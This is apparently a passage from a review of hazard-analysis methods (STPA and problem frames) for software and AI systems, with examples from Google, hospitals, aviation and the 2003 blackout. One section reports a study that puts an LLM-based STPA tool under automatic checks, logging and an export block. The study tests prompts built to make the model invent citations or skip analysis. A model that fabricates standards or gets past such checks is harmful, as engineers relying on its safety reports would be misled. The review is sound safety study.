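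*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), a paper from a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA pilot at Google. It quotes the conclusion that an STPA at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 other major incidents". The quotation comes from a 2021 report by Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, so a co-author of the STPA handbook helped to assess the pilot. Thomas still works with Google staff, and taught a workshop exercise with two of them, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, in March 2026.

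To produce a figure like this, someone has to match the scenarios in the analysis to past incidents, then judge whether engineers would have taken each scenario seriously, prioritised it over the other findings and fixed it correctly before the incident. The quoted conclusion includes the word "likely" but gives no criteria for these judgements. Falzone and his colleague Ben Treynor Sloss returned to the subject in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX in December 2024, but neither repeated nor explained the figure.

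The blog Entropic Thoughts describes an STPA of the system behind an Amazon Web Services outage. Its author worked from limited public information and concluded that even an amateur outsider could have uncovered the problems beforehand. That may be right, but the author had the benefit of hindsight, already knowing which system to examine and that something in it had gone badly wrong.

A similar doubt applies to the main example in the USENIX article. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its quota. In 2021 the rightsizer received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota well below what the service was using. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not tell anyone that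 the change was pending. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

Engineers had given a lot of attention to the rule for adjusting quotas and much less to the usage figures it relied on. Falzone and Sloss say that the possibility of a wrong usage figure "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the rightsizer. They don't say whether they did the analysis before the outage. If they did it afterwards, the case shows that STPA can explain an outage, which is easier than predicting one.

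Klein and colleagues offer better evidence from Google Maps. An outside organisation regularly sends Google a complete list of closed roads. The original design compared each new list with the previous one and sent Google Maps only the differences. Suppose 25th Street appears on the list for the first time, but the command to mark it closed never reaches Google Maps. The next list also includes the street, so the comparison finds no difference and the system never resends the command. Drivers still see an open road, although every component is working as designed.

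In STPA's terms, the system had a wrong process model, because it was designed as if Google Maps always matched the last list. The engineers added feedback to the design on which closures Google Maps was showing. Anyone can check this flaw by following the steps, without guessing how people would have reacted to a warning. According to Klein and colleagues, the analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, whereas dealing with the flaw after launch would have taken months. They do not compare STPA with an ordinary design review, which might also have found the flaw.

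### Effort and expertise

The reported effort required for an STPA varies widely. MIT's *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes one of the less time-consuming examples, an analysis of a programme for training staff to use generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months.

| Analysis | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart experiment | Seven students for about two hours | A list of requirements for one small system |
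| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects, and the estimate of four avoidable incidents |
| Complex systems at Google | "Engineer-weeks" per analysis | Hundreds of scenarios in total |
| Google Maps road closures | 26 engineer-hours | A design flaw found before it caused an incident |
| AI training programme | About 50 hours in total | An analysis its presenters call "not exhaustive" |

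None of these figures confirms Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA is cheaper than the alternatives. STPA was the slowest of the three methods in the Stuttgart experiment, the only direct comparison of time here. The Google figures don't compare STPA with another method, and most of them probably leave out the cost of learning it.

Teaching STPA can take substantial effort, judging by Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. He found that examples such as the Mars Polar Lander did not convince software engineers that the method applied to their work. A two-day course on control structures gave participants a solid start, but was too short for them to learn how much detail to include. The seven people in the first class also brought seven different systems, more than the instructors could easily learn about. A later three-day workshop covered every step of STPA. Registration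 filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

Holthaus's solution is for teams to start the analysis themselves, using recorded lessons and templates, and bring in an expert later. In its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google also describes adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software.

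*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* responds to the objection that STPA is too laborious by arguing that analysts can concentrate on the losses that matter most and reuse parts of one analysis in the next. It adds that the effort should be in proportion to the potential harm, and that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. Where expertise is lacking, the paper argues that people can learn a systematic method through courses or with help from consultants. These are reasonable arguments for trying STPA, and Google's experience suggests that a small analysis can be worth the effort. But an organisation that narrows the analysis to save time also gives up some of the thoroughness that is meant to distinguish STPA from older methods. The training results also suggest that a course alone does not produce many analysts.

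### Probabilities and completeness

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is. In the hospital example, it can show that LS-1 and late test results could each leave a high-risk patient untreated, but not which of them would harm more patients in a year. The hospital might need to know that if it could afford to fix only one.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* replies that there is little data for calculating new and severe risks, so expert judgement may be the best guide available. This is a good answer for a danger without precedent, and the airliner batteries described earlier show how misleading a calculated probability can be. The answer is weaker where data exist, as in the hospital, which can count how often test results arrive late and should use that figure alongside the STPA analysis. Klein and colleagues rank possible fixes by effort and impact, which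 helps a team decide where to begin but still depends on judgement.

It is harder to establish whether an STPA analysis is complete. STPA provides a complete set of prompts, though Klein and colleagues describe its output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways" a system can have a loss. For the hospital's four control actions, a full table of UCAs has 16 cells. Filling them all ensures that analysts ask about a late alert, but not that they think of every context in which an alert would be late, or that the control structure includes everyone who matters. The data team that prepares the retrained model, for example, is not one of the three controllers. The table therefore has no cell for a decision by that team to leave out patients with incomplete records, and analysts would consider it only if it occurred to them while writing loss scenarios.

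*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* makes the more modest argument that the coverage of an unsystematic analysis is hard to check. With STPA, a reviewer can at least see which actions the analysts considered and which controllers they left out. This is an advantage over unstructured discussion, though FMEA and fault trees also leave a checkable record.

### Language models as analysts

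Filling in a large table is tedious, so engineers have begun to give the job to language models. In early work, Diemert and Weber's 2023 paper examined whether these models can assist in hazard analysis, and Qi and colleagues did a case study of STPA using ChatGPT. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests that STPA suits language models because it breaks the work into small, linked tasks that people can check. The paper also cites Graydon and Lehman, who studied using language models to write safety arguments and advised treating such uses as experimental until research shows that they are valid.

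A language model used for STPA can cite a safety standard that does not exist or write a requirement too vague to test. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers had used tools based on such models to analyse aircraft, infusion pumps and brakes, but had not analysed the tools themselves. The team built an STPA tool around a language model and applied STPA to it, an approach they call meta-STPA.

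In their tool, the model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a slot for each type of UCA under each control action, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording and unverified standards. If a check fails, the program will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the check.

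For the meta-STPA, Tetteh and colleagues treated the model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. One of the unsafe control actions they identified was sending out a report that still contained errors, which the block on exports is meant to prevent. They derived eight "meta-safety principles" from this analysis for the machinery around the model. These include logging every call to the model, recording which version produced each result, and guarding against tampered system descriptions. Another 21 "tool principles" cover the model's output. For example, the output must not contain invented standards, every constraint must be testable, and the analysis must be described as incomplete.

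The researchers first tried the tool on three conventional systems: a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing controller. They gave five language models the same instructions. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 UCAs per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The systems were the same, so this fourfold difference is another reason not to treat the number of findings as a measure of quality. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The number of UCAs also varied with the wording of the input, ranging from 48 to 80 when Tetteh and colleagues described their own tool at three different lengths without changing its components.

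A filled slot may also contain no analysis. Eight of the responses from the model DeepSeek-V3 were cut off, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". It logged the reason, but someone who saw only the table could mistake these entries for considered answers.

In the next experiment, Tetteh and colleagues tested the principles with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or skipping a type of UCA, and graded 300 responses from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 with no principles in the instructions and 1.85 with the 21 tool principles. A general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Adding the eight meta-safety principles also made almost no difference, as the researchers expected, because those principles govern logging and exports, which single requests do not test. The scores show that specific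 instructions made the model follow the researchers' rules more often, but not that it found more real hazards.

Tetteh and colleagues also asked whether a model would arrive at the same principles by analysing the tool for itself. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, between them mentioned 18 of the 21 tool principles and all eight meta-safety principles. A weaker pair mentioned 12 tool principles and three meta-safety principles. The researchers conclude that a capable model can derive the principles from the tool's design, but the models' instructions already contained all 29. A program scored the answers by searching for key phrases, so a match does not prove that the model understood the problem.

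Two other results make simple copying less likely. The same instructions produced almost no mention of the meta-safety principles when the system was an emergency brake. And when the researchers removed the principles, the weaker pair mentioned six of the eight, more than it had with them. Repeat runs narrowed the gap to an average of 4.7 without the principles and 3.0 with them. An earlier trial had suggested that coverage jumped when the model received the full set, but Tetteh and colleagues report that they could not reproduce this result.

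The researchers had no human experts to compare the models with. A second language model, used as a judge, agreed only moderately with the phrase-matching program about which principles an analysis contained. The logs, version records and export block exist as working code, but the researchers have not tested whether these features lead to better analyses or safer systems. They plan to calibrate the scoring against the judgement of practising safety engineers. Until then, they say, a qualified reviewer should check the tool's output, because it can still miss dangers specific to a field or misjudge how serious they are.

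## Problem frames: what the software must achieve in the world

The hospital's analysts could write scenario LS-1 only because someone noticed that the outcome records reflected treatment as well as risk. With problem frames, analysts write down their assumptions about such records from the start, so someone can check them. Michael Jackson developed the approach in the 1990s. *Problem frames and software engineering* (Jackson, 2005) describes it as a way of looking at software problems, not a development method, so it has no fixed sequence of steps, whereas STPA has four.

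### Requirement, specification and world

Jackson divides a software problem into a machine, a problem world and a requirement. The machine is a computer running the software that the developers have to write. The problem world is the part of the physical world that the customer wants to affect. Jackson (2002), in *Problem Frames*, gives the example of a computer that controls a sluice gate in an irrigation system. A small motor raises and lowers the gate, and sensors detect when it reaches the top or bottom. The developers need three descriptions:

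- **The requirement, R**, is what the customer wants to be true in the world. The gate must be fully open for 10 minutes in every three hours and fully shut the rest of the time.
- **The specification, S**, is how the machine must behave where it meets the world. When the 10 minutes begin, it sends the pulses that start the motor, and it stops the motor when the top sensor comes on.
- **The domain assumptions, W**, are how the world behaves. Those pulses make the motor raise the gate, and the top sensor comes on only when the gate is fully open.

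The developers must then show that S and W together imply R:

S, W ⊨ R

In other words, R must be true whenever S and W are both true.

The pulses and sensor signals are shared phenomena, events and states that belong to both the machine and the world. S can refer only to these, because the machine has no other contact with the world. R is about whether the gate is open or shut, which the machine cannot observe directly. W connects S to R. It must also hold "independently of the machine's behaviour", in Jackson's words, a condition that matters for the hospital.

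Jackson contrasts this with the view of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to focus on meeting the specification and let others ask whether it was the right one. Jackson thinks developers still tend to describe the machine when they set out to describe the world.

### Frames and their concerns

A problem frame is a pattern for a class of problems that developers already know how to solve. Real systems usually combine several frames.

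| Frame | What the machine must do | Jackson's example |
|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Make part of the world behave in a set way | The sluice gate |
| Commanded behaviour | Control part of the world as an operator directs | Starting and stopping a conveyor belt |
| Information display | Show the state of part of the world | A car's speedometer and odometer |
| Workpieces | Carry out a user's edits to a document | A list of parties and guests |
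| Transformation | Turn input data into output data by set rules | Statistics on the messages in a mailbox |

Each frame has a frame concern, which is the form that the argument from S and W to R takes for that kind of problem. In a required behaviour problem, the developers have to find a rule for sending commands that produces the behaviour, and show that the machine receives the information it needs in time. They also have to consider, for example, where the gate is when the computer starts and whether some sequence of commands could damage the motor.

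The sluice gate is what Jackson calls a causal domain, because it responds predictably to commands. People are "biddable", meaning that a machine can give them instructions but cannot make them comply. *Problem Frame Transformations* (Seater and Daniel Jackson of MIT, 2006) shows the difference with a traffic light on a stretch of road that can carry traffic in only one direction at a time. The requirement is that cars going in opposite directions are never on the stretch together, but the control unit can only switch lights on and off. W must therefore include the assumption that drivers enter only on green.

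In an information display problem, the developers must show that the machine can compute what to display from the signals it receives. A car's odometer counts turns of a wheel, so W includes the distance the car covers per turn. If the software uses 2.0 metres and the owner fits tyres that cover 1.9, the odometer will overstate the distance by about 5%.

The signals available at any one moment are often not enough, a problem Jackson calls an information deficit. The usual solution is to store a model of the world, such as a database, and work from that. Developers then have to show that the display matches the model and that the model matches the world.

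### Correct software and a false assumption

If W is false, software can meet its specification and still cause harm. *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, uses the 1993 crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in Warsaw as an example. An aircraft must not engage its thrust reversers, which slow it down after landing, while it is in the air. The developers assumed that an aircraft on the ground would have at least 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear, or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The software blocked the reversers unless one of these conditions held. In Warsaw, the wheels slid on the wet runway and the wind kept weight off one landing gear. Neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown, so the software blocked the reversers as specified, and the aircraft overran the runway.

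The textbook calls the requirement good and attributes the accident to the assumption. But the accident violated a second requirement, that pilots must be able to use the reversers once the aircraft has landed. It did not violate the requirement as the chapter states it, because the reversers never engaged in the air. Analysts would have had to write down both requirements to see why the assumption was dangerous. STPA's table of unsafe control actions would prompt them to do so, because it has rows for both "provided" and "not provided".

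Analysts can use problem frames to look for hazards by taking each assumption in W, asking when it could be false, and working out what the machine would do then. Testing the code against S does not reveal these cases.

### Deriving a specification: the radiotherapy log

*The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)* (2019), a survey of methods for describing requirements, says that problem frames clearly distinguish a system from its environment but that their diagrams have no precise semantics. Seater and Jackson, in *Requirement Progression in Problem Frames Applied to a Proton Therapy System*, add some precision by writing R, S and W in formal logic.

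The example is a simplified version of the control system at the Burr Proton Therapy Center in Boston. The system delivers radiation in short bursts and logs them. If something interrupts a treatment, clinicians need an accurate log to resume it without risking an overdose. The requirement is that the number of log entries and the number of dose units the patient has received never differ by more than one. The control software can only request bursts and log entries and receive acknowledgements, so it cannot observe either number.

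Seater and Jackson restate the requirement in steps, each time in terms closer to the machine's own signals. At each step they add a "breadcrumb", an assumption about one part of the world, and must show that the breadcrumb and the new statement together imply the old one.

| Step | Part of the world | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log | It holds at least as many entries as it has acknowledged, and no more than the software has requested |
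| 2 | Patient | Each burst delivers exactly one dose unit, and no radiation comes from elsewhere |
| 3 | Beam equipment | It delivers only bursts that the software has requested, and acknowledges exactly those it delivers |

After the third step, the statement mentions only requests and acknowledgements, so it can serve as the specification. The software must request a log entry with every burst and wait for both acknowledgements before it requests the next pair. Suppose it has requested *n* bursts. At most one burst and one log entry can be unacknowledged, so the patient has received *n* or *n* − 1 units and the log has *n* or *n* − 1 entries. The two numbers therefore differ by at most one. Seater and Jackson checked each step with the Alloy Analyzer, a program that searched for counterexamples up to a fixed size.

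The program can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but someone who knows the equipment has to judge whether the assumptions are true. If a fault doubled the radiation in each burst, the software would still meet its specification, but the log would record only half the actual dose.

Seater and Jackson say that an analyst can make the mistake of assuming more than the argument needs, which gives the experts more to verify. Their own third assumption does this by requiring an acknowledgement for every burst delivered, although they accept elsewhere that the network may lose messages. The argument needs only the weaker assumption that the equipment never acknowledges a burst it did not deliver. If an acknowledgement went missing, the software would stop requesting bursts and the log would still be accurate to within one unit.

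### Diagnosing the 2003 blackout

Analysts can also use problem frames to investigate a failure. In *Are Your Lights Off?*, Tun, Jackson and colleagues (2009) applied them to the power cut that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003. They worked from the official report and concentrated on two software failures, leaving aside causes such as overgrown trees and poor training.

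The first failure was at MISO, an organisation that coordinated part of the Midwestern grid. One of its programs, the state estimator, updated a model of the grid every five minutes, and another used the model to warn operators of trouble. At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a poor result. An analyst switched off its automatic trigger to fix the problem, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but further changes on the grid kept the tools effectively out of service until 16:04, about when the blackout began.

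Tun and colleagues treat the trigger as a commanded behaviour problem. The software obeyed the analyst, but W included the assumption that he would always give the right commands, which is too much to assume of a biddable domain. This leads them to raise two concerns for developers of future systems. The reminder concern is whether the software should remind people that they have overridden it. The system precedence concern is whether the software should ever take back control.

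A third concern, outdated information, applies to the program that issued the warnings. Tun and colleagues suggest that the program should have alerted operators once the model was more than 30 minutes old. That alert would have come at about 12:45, nearly two hours before anyone noticed the problem.

The second failure was in a power company's alarm software. It stopped working without any indication, and operators kept relying on outdated information. Tun and colleagues call this a silent failure. Their remedy is a separate monitor that receives the same danger signals and alerts the operators if the main program raises no alarm.

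Tun and colleagues conclude that problem frames were effective in diagnosing these causes, although the official report had already described the forgotten trigger and the missing warning about the alarm system. The frames helped the team turn known causes into questions that other developers can ask, but the study does not show that developers would have asked them before the blackout. It covers one case and does not compare problem frames with another method.

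### Software that learns from examples

Developers of conventional software write S. With machine learning, they choose examples and a training procedure, and training produces the rule the software follows. W must then include a new assumption that the training examples represent the conditions in which people will use the software.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on automatic brakes in a driving simulator. The brakes relied on an image-recognition model trained on a general collection of images. The model consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, and also missed them in moderate fog. The requirement to avoid pedestrians had not changed and the braking rule worked as designed, but the training images did not adequately represent children or fog.

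The researchers tried several repairs:

- After further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians, the collision rate in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Training on 50 examples of failures made almost no difference.
- Applying the brakes partially at low confidence, without retraining the model, reduced collisions with children to 2 in 25 runs.
- A larger model was more accurate, but the car still braked too late at short range. Bennaceur and colleagues blame slower processing, but the difference was only 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres.

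The 1,000 examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator, so they brought the training data closer to the test conditions, but not necessarily to real streets. Developers can also repair the argument by narrowing W, for instance by excluding extreme fog from the conditions they claim to cover. That makes the argument valid again, but the car also needs a way to avoid driving in such fog.

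People's reactions to the software can also make an assumption false. *Gathering Requirements* describes a watch that detects falls and calls for help. An embarrassed wearer might report that no fall happened, and the developers might then train the next model on that false report.

Bennaceur and colleagues use the same argument from S and W to R, but analyse it with KAOS, a method that breaks goals into smaller ones. Little published work applies problem frames themselves to machine learning. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, applies them to agents based on language models. An agent that books travel might take a successful response from the booking system as proof that the booking exists. Park would have it look for a confirmation email, ask a person to approve the itinerary, and use the confirmed result in its next action. He argues that repeating this cycle brings the agent closer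 to meeting R, and offers two worked cases as a "conceptual proof". His equation expresses this convergence but does not establish it, since convergence depends on the checks being right. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) borrows Jackson's vocabulary for software that language models write.

In fairness research, "problem formulation" means choosing what a model should predict, and the dispute is often about who gets to choose. Jackson's frames, by contrast, help developers meet a customer's requirement, but they don't help them decide whose needs it should reflect.

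### The assumptions behind the hospital alert

For the hospital, R is the safety constraint SC-1: a patient at high risk must receive early treatment. S says that the software sends an alert for any patient whose score is 0.20 or more, and that the hospital retrains the model each quarter on recorded outcomes. R is about risk and treatment, while S is about scores, records and alerts. The analysts need at least four assumptions to connect them:

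| | Assumption | Part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| W-1 | Recorded outcomes show patients' risk without early treatment | Outcome records |
| W-2 | The test results and vital signs that reach the software describe the patient's current condition | Monitoring |
| W-3 | The next quarter's patients resemble those in the records | Patients |
| W-4 | The ward team gives early treatment to every patient for whom it receives an alert | Ward team |

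Suppose nobody in the example's high-risk group received early treatment before the hospital introduced the alert. W-1 was true at that time, but it became false once the alert led the ward team to treat most of the group early, as in LS-1.

W-1 fails Jackson's condition that W must hold independently of the machine's behaviour. The analysts can test each assumption against this condition by asking whether it would still be true with the software in use, and they can do this before any misleading records exist.

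The test also shows that W-1 and W-4 conflict. If the ward team acts on the alerts, as described in W-4, the recorded outcomes no longer show untreated risk, so W-1 becomes less accurate the better the alert works.

Formal logic might not expose this conflict. Contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion, including R, so a program that checked only whether S and W imply R would accept the argument. Checking one step at a time, as Seater and Jackson do, could also miss the conflict, because W-1 is about the records and W-4 is about the ward team. The analysts would also have to check that S and all the assumptions can be true together.

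The hospital has to change S so that retraining uses the kind of estimate R-1 requires, and replace W-1 with the assumptions behind that estimate. One such assumption might be that untreated patients are comparable to treated ones once the hospital adjusts for recorded differences. Dropping W-4 would not help, because R depends on the team responding.

### Domain assumptions and process models

W resembles the process model in STPA, but either can be wrong without the other. A process model is a controller's representation of the world while the system runs, whereas W is what the developers assume about the world when they argue that the system will work. In the Mars Polar Lander, the process model was the stored value meaning "touchdown has occurred", and the corresponding assumption in W was that two consecutive touchdown readings meant a landing. That assumption was already false when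 the programmers relied on it, but the stored value became wrong only during the descent.

An assumption can also be false even when every controller's process model is correct. On a short-staffed ward, the software may score a patient correctly and the nurses may know that the patient is ill, but W-4 is false because nobody is free to start treatment. STPA would treat this as an action that is not carried out.

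Literature searches found no published work that combines problem frames with STPA, although some may exist. The hospital example suggests that, for each process model in the control structure, analysts could write down what must be true of the world for the controller's feedback to keep that process model accurate, then ask whether using the system would change this. The safety committee trusts the retrained model because its predictions match the recorded outcomes, but this justifies its trust only if W-1 is true. The analysts would therefore have to examine W-1 before they reached the loss scenarios.

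## STPA for machine-learning models and software agents

In scenario LS-1, the hospital's retrained model predicts recorded outcomes, as the hospital trained it to do. Better accuracy would not remove the hazard, because a more accurate model would reproduce the effect of treatment on those records even more closely. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes a similar argument about AI in general.

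### Reliable models and unsafe systems

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe criticises AI safety research for concentrating on a model's internal parts, such as its objective and input data, and paying less attention to how people use it.

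Dobbe uses the example of police who predict crime with a model to show that reliability is not sufficient. Developers can adjust the model until its outputs meet a numerical standard of fairness, but officers still choose how to act on the predictions. If they already police some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests can become training data for the next model. An analyst who tests only the model will miss this loop, so Dobbe would include the officers and the source of the data within the system boundary. In the hospital, the equivalent boundary includes the ward team and the outcome records.

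A system can be safe even with an unreliable model if something else catches the model's errors. Dobbe advises engineers to expect that models will fail and to scrutinise the safeguards. He considers a model's training objective a poor substitute for safeguards because it combines many different dangers in one function without requiring anyone to spell them out.

To find missing safeguards, he asks four questions about a controller: what it must achieve and avoid, whether it can affect the process, whether it can observe the state of the process, and whether it has an adequate model of how the process behaves. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system played a part. He thinks the system's designers should have modelled what a false accusation does to a family, and that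 they would then have seen the need for constraints, such as a proper way to contest the verdict.

Dobbe argues from past accidents and does not carry out an STPA. He calls it naive to expect these strategies to transfer easily, because AI is so flexible that its constraints and control structures are hard to define. He expects that one benefit of the attempt may be learning when not to use AI at all.

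### Safety practice and learned components

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines how well existing safety practices handle machine learning in cars, medical robots, power grids and other physical systems. The best image-recognition program it cites misclassifies 3% of the pictures in a standard test, while a common target for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts errors per picture and the second describes a whole system. But the gap is so large that the committee does not expect existing machine-learning methods to close it. Engineers therefore have to design systems that stay safe when the machine-learning component is wrong.

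For example, they might back up a camera with radar and lidar, which detect objects with radio waves and laser light. If six recognition systems each made errors 3% of the time, and did so independently, the chance of all six being wrong at once would be low enough:

0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

However, this calculation makes the same assumption of independence that failed for the airliner batteries, and heavy rain can degrade several sensors at once.

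Established safety practice includes hazard analysis, FMEA, redundancy, code analysis and testing against requirements. It normally relies on a written specification for each component, but a learned component has training examples instead. The National Academies committee doubts that conventional ways of checking code will be enough for learned components.

Another common safeguard is to restrict a system to conditions in which engineers have shown it to be safe. A driver-assistance system might operate only on motorways, by day and in good weather. It must then recognise when those conditions no longer hold, and if it uses a learned component to detect fog, that component will sometimes be wrong too. The committee also wants each learned component to have an alarm for inputs unlike its training data. Engineers can test the alarm on unusual examples kept out of training, but they cannot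 know before deployment whether those examples resemble the unusual inputs the system will meet in use.

The committee describes a promising approach in which engineers divide the operating conditions into scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and have a separate team collect the test data. Ordinary training can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on rare cases, and separate targets guard against this. But they would not protect the hospital from LS-1 if the test data came from the same misleading records.

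The committee's work reflects knowledge at the end of 2024 and does not focus on software-only systems such as chatbots.

### What changes when the controller is learned

In the fourth step of an STPA, analysts look for flaws in a controller's algorithm. For the Mars Polar Lander, they could have read the code and seen that it did not reset the touchdown variable. A neural network's decision rule is not written out in code like this. It results from training, which adjusts a large number of numerical settings, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that developers do not control what the model learns and do not always understand it. Analysts can study a pilot's training and ask the pilot for reasons, even though they cannot read the pilot's mind. With a learned model, they mostly have to infer the rule from its behaviour. The National Academies committee mentions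 a program for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

Developers are also less sure what a learned controller can do. They measure its performance on test data, and the result may not hold elsewhere. For example, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital for military veterans, because conditions that were rare in its training data are common there.

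Outputs can be harder to analyse too. The hospital's software either sends an alert or does not, but an image generator can produce an enormous variety of pictures. "Provides an image" is too vague to analyse until someone specifies what might be wrong with the image and whom it could harm.

Analysts can respond to all three difficulties by examining the development process as well as the finished model. The people who build a model issue commands and receive feedback, so their work has a control structure of its own. The hospital's original diagram left out the data team, which makes most of these decisions:

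| Stage | Decision | What the decision-makers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data team chooses which patient records to use | Which patients received early treatment, and whose records are missing |
| Training | The data team chooses what the model should predict | Whether the recorded outcome is a good measure of untreated risk |
| Evaluation | The data team chooses which results to report | Which patient groups an average could hide |
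| Release | The safety committee approves or rejects the retrained model | Whether the model misses high-risk patients |

With the data team in the diagram, the analysts can add an unsafe control action:

- UCA-7: The data team provides training records that do not show who received early treatment, when the ward team has treated most of a high-risk group early [H-1].

UCA-7 happens before UCA-5, the committee's unsafe approval, so catching it gives the hospital another chance to prevent that approval. The analysts would ask why the team might do this. Perhaps treatment times are in another database, and nobody has told the team that alerts have changed how the ward treats patients. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a company that uses an AI coding agent on its own software.

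### PHASE: three case studies

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA needs major changes for AI by applying it to three real systems. One uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The researchers turned the results into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), for people without training in system safety.

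| | Sepsis warning | Insulin dosing | Storyboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Linear regression | Reinforcement learning | Text-to-image generator |
| Purpose | Warn clinicians of a dangerous infection in premature babies | Adjust doses for people with diabetes | Help artists plan videos |
| Human role | A clinician makes the final decision | Nobody approves each dose | The artist writes the prompts |
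| Examples of losses | Death or injury; loss of privacy | Death or injury; loss of comfort and autonomy | Loss of creativity; loss of diversity |
| Example of an unsafe control action | The data team selects variables that already reflect clinicians' suspicions | The pump does not release enough insulin | Developers set a safety filter's threshold badly |

The data team's error in the sepsis case would be easy to miss. The warning is meant to identify sick babies before clinicians suspect an infection. If the model learns from signs that clinicians already suspect one, it may score well in tests but give little or no early warning in use. An analyst who began with the finished model might find those test scores reassuring.

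Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for each system, covering different parts of its development and use, and made a control diagram for each of the nine boundaries. In the storyboard case, one diagram showed no feedback from the data scientist to the analyst who sets safety requirements for the data. The researchers suggested that the process may need a formal approval step for data quality at that point. Other scenarios involved users who misunderstood a system and safety staff who did not have time to review a dataset before launch.

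They concluded that the steps of STPA "readily apply" to AI, with a few adaptations. They added losses such as unfairness and reduced autonomy to the usual deaths, injuries and damage. To find such losses, they recommend regulations, published lists of algorithmic harms, and research with affected communities. The guideline lists possible boundaries along the development process and sorts unsafe control actions into three groups: malfunctions, poor decisions or misuse, and communication failures.

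Some of these adaptations mix concepts that the STPA handbook keeps separate. "Malfunction" and "poor communication" explain why an action was unsafe, and Leveson and Thomas leave such explanations to the fourth step. One of the hazards in the sepsis case is that the system creates a model or output "that is not interpretable". This makes some sense if the system boundary encloses only model development, but it does not describe a dangerous state of the baby's care. The warning a clinician receives can be correct or wrong whether or not the model is interpretable.

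The case studies show that people who know STPA can apply it to quite different kinds of AI. Rismani and colleagues did not compare STPA with another method, so it remains unclear from these studies whether it finds more real dangers. The lead author carried out the analyses, the co-authors reviewed them, and the team checked the findings against published research and with experts. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline, and their comments helped make it clearer.

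Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that diagrams of control and feedback leave out much of how people influence one another and make decisions together. They argue that PHASE can account for changes over time, since analysts can update the diagram as a model or an organisation changes, but analysts can only do this if they notice the change.

### RL-STPA: testing a trained program

PHASE relies mainly on reasoning about the system and its developers. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, replace part of that reasoning with experiments on the trained program. Their method is for reinforcement learning, where the result of training is a "policy" that selects an action for each situation. They reinterpret the steps of STPA as follows:

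| Step | Ordinary STPA | RL-STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | Analysts identify losses, hazards and constraints | The same |
| Model the system | Analysts draw a control structure | Analysts divide the mission into phases, or "subtasks" |
| Identify unsafe control actions | Analysts examine each controller's commands | Analysts examine what the policy might do in each subtask |
| Identify loss scenarios | Analysts reason about causes | Engineers run the policy under disturbances and study the failures |
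| Set requirements | Analysts write constraints on the design | Analysts limit the operating conditions and change the training |

The developers then retrain the policy and repeat the analysis from the second step until the results are acceptable. They train the policy on the whole mission, so it can learn behaviour that spans several phases, but test it one subtask at a time. The disturbances can include wind, fog, sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands.

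The test case is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and leave the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The researchers divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, but they report results only for obstacle avoidance. In these tests, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the other side.

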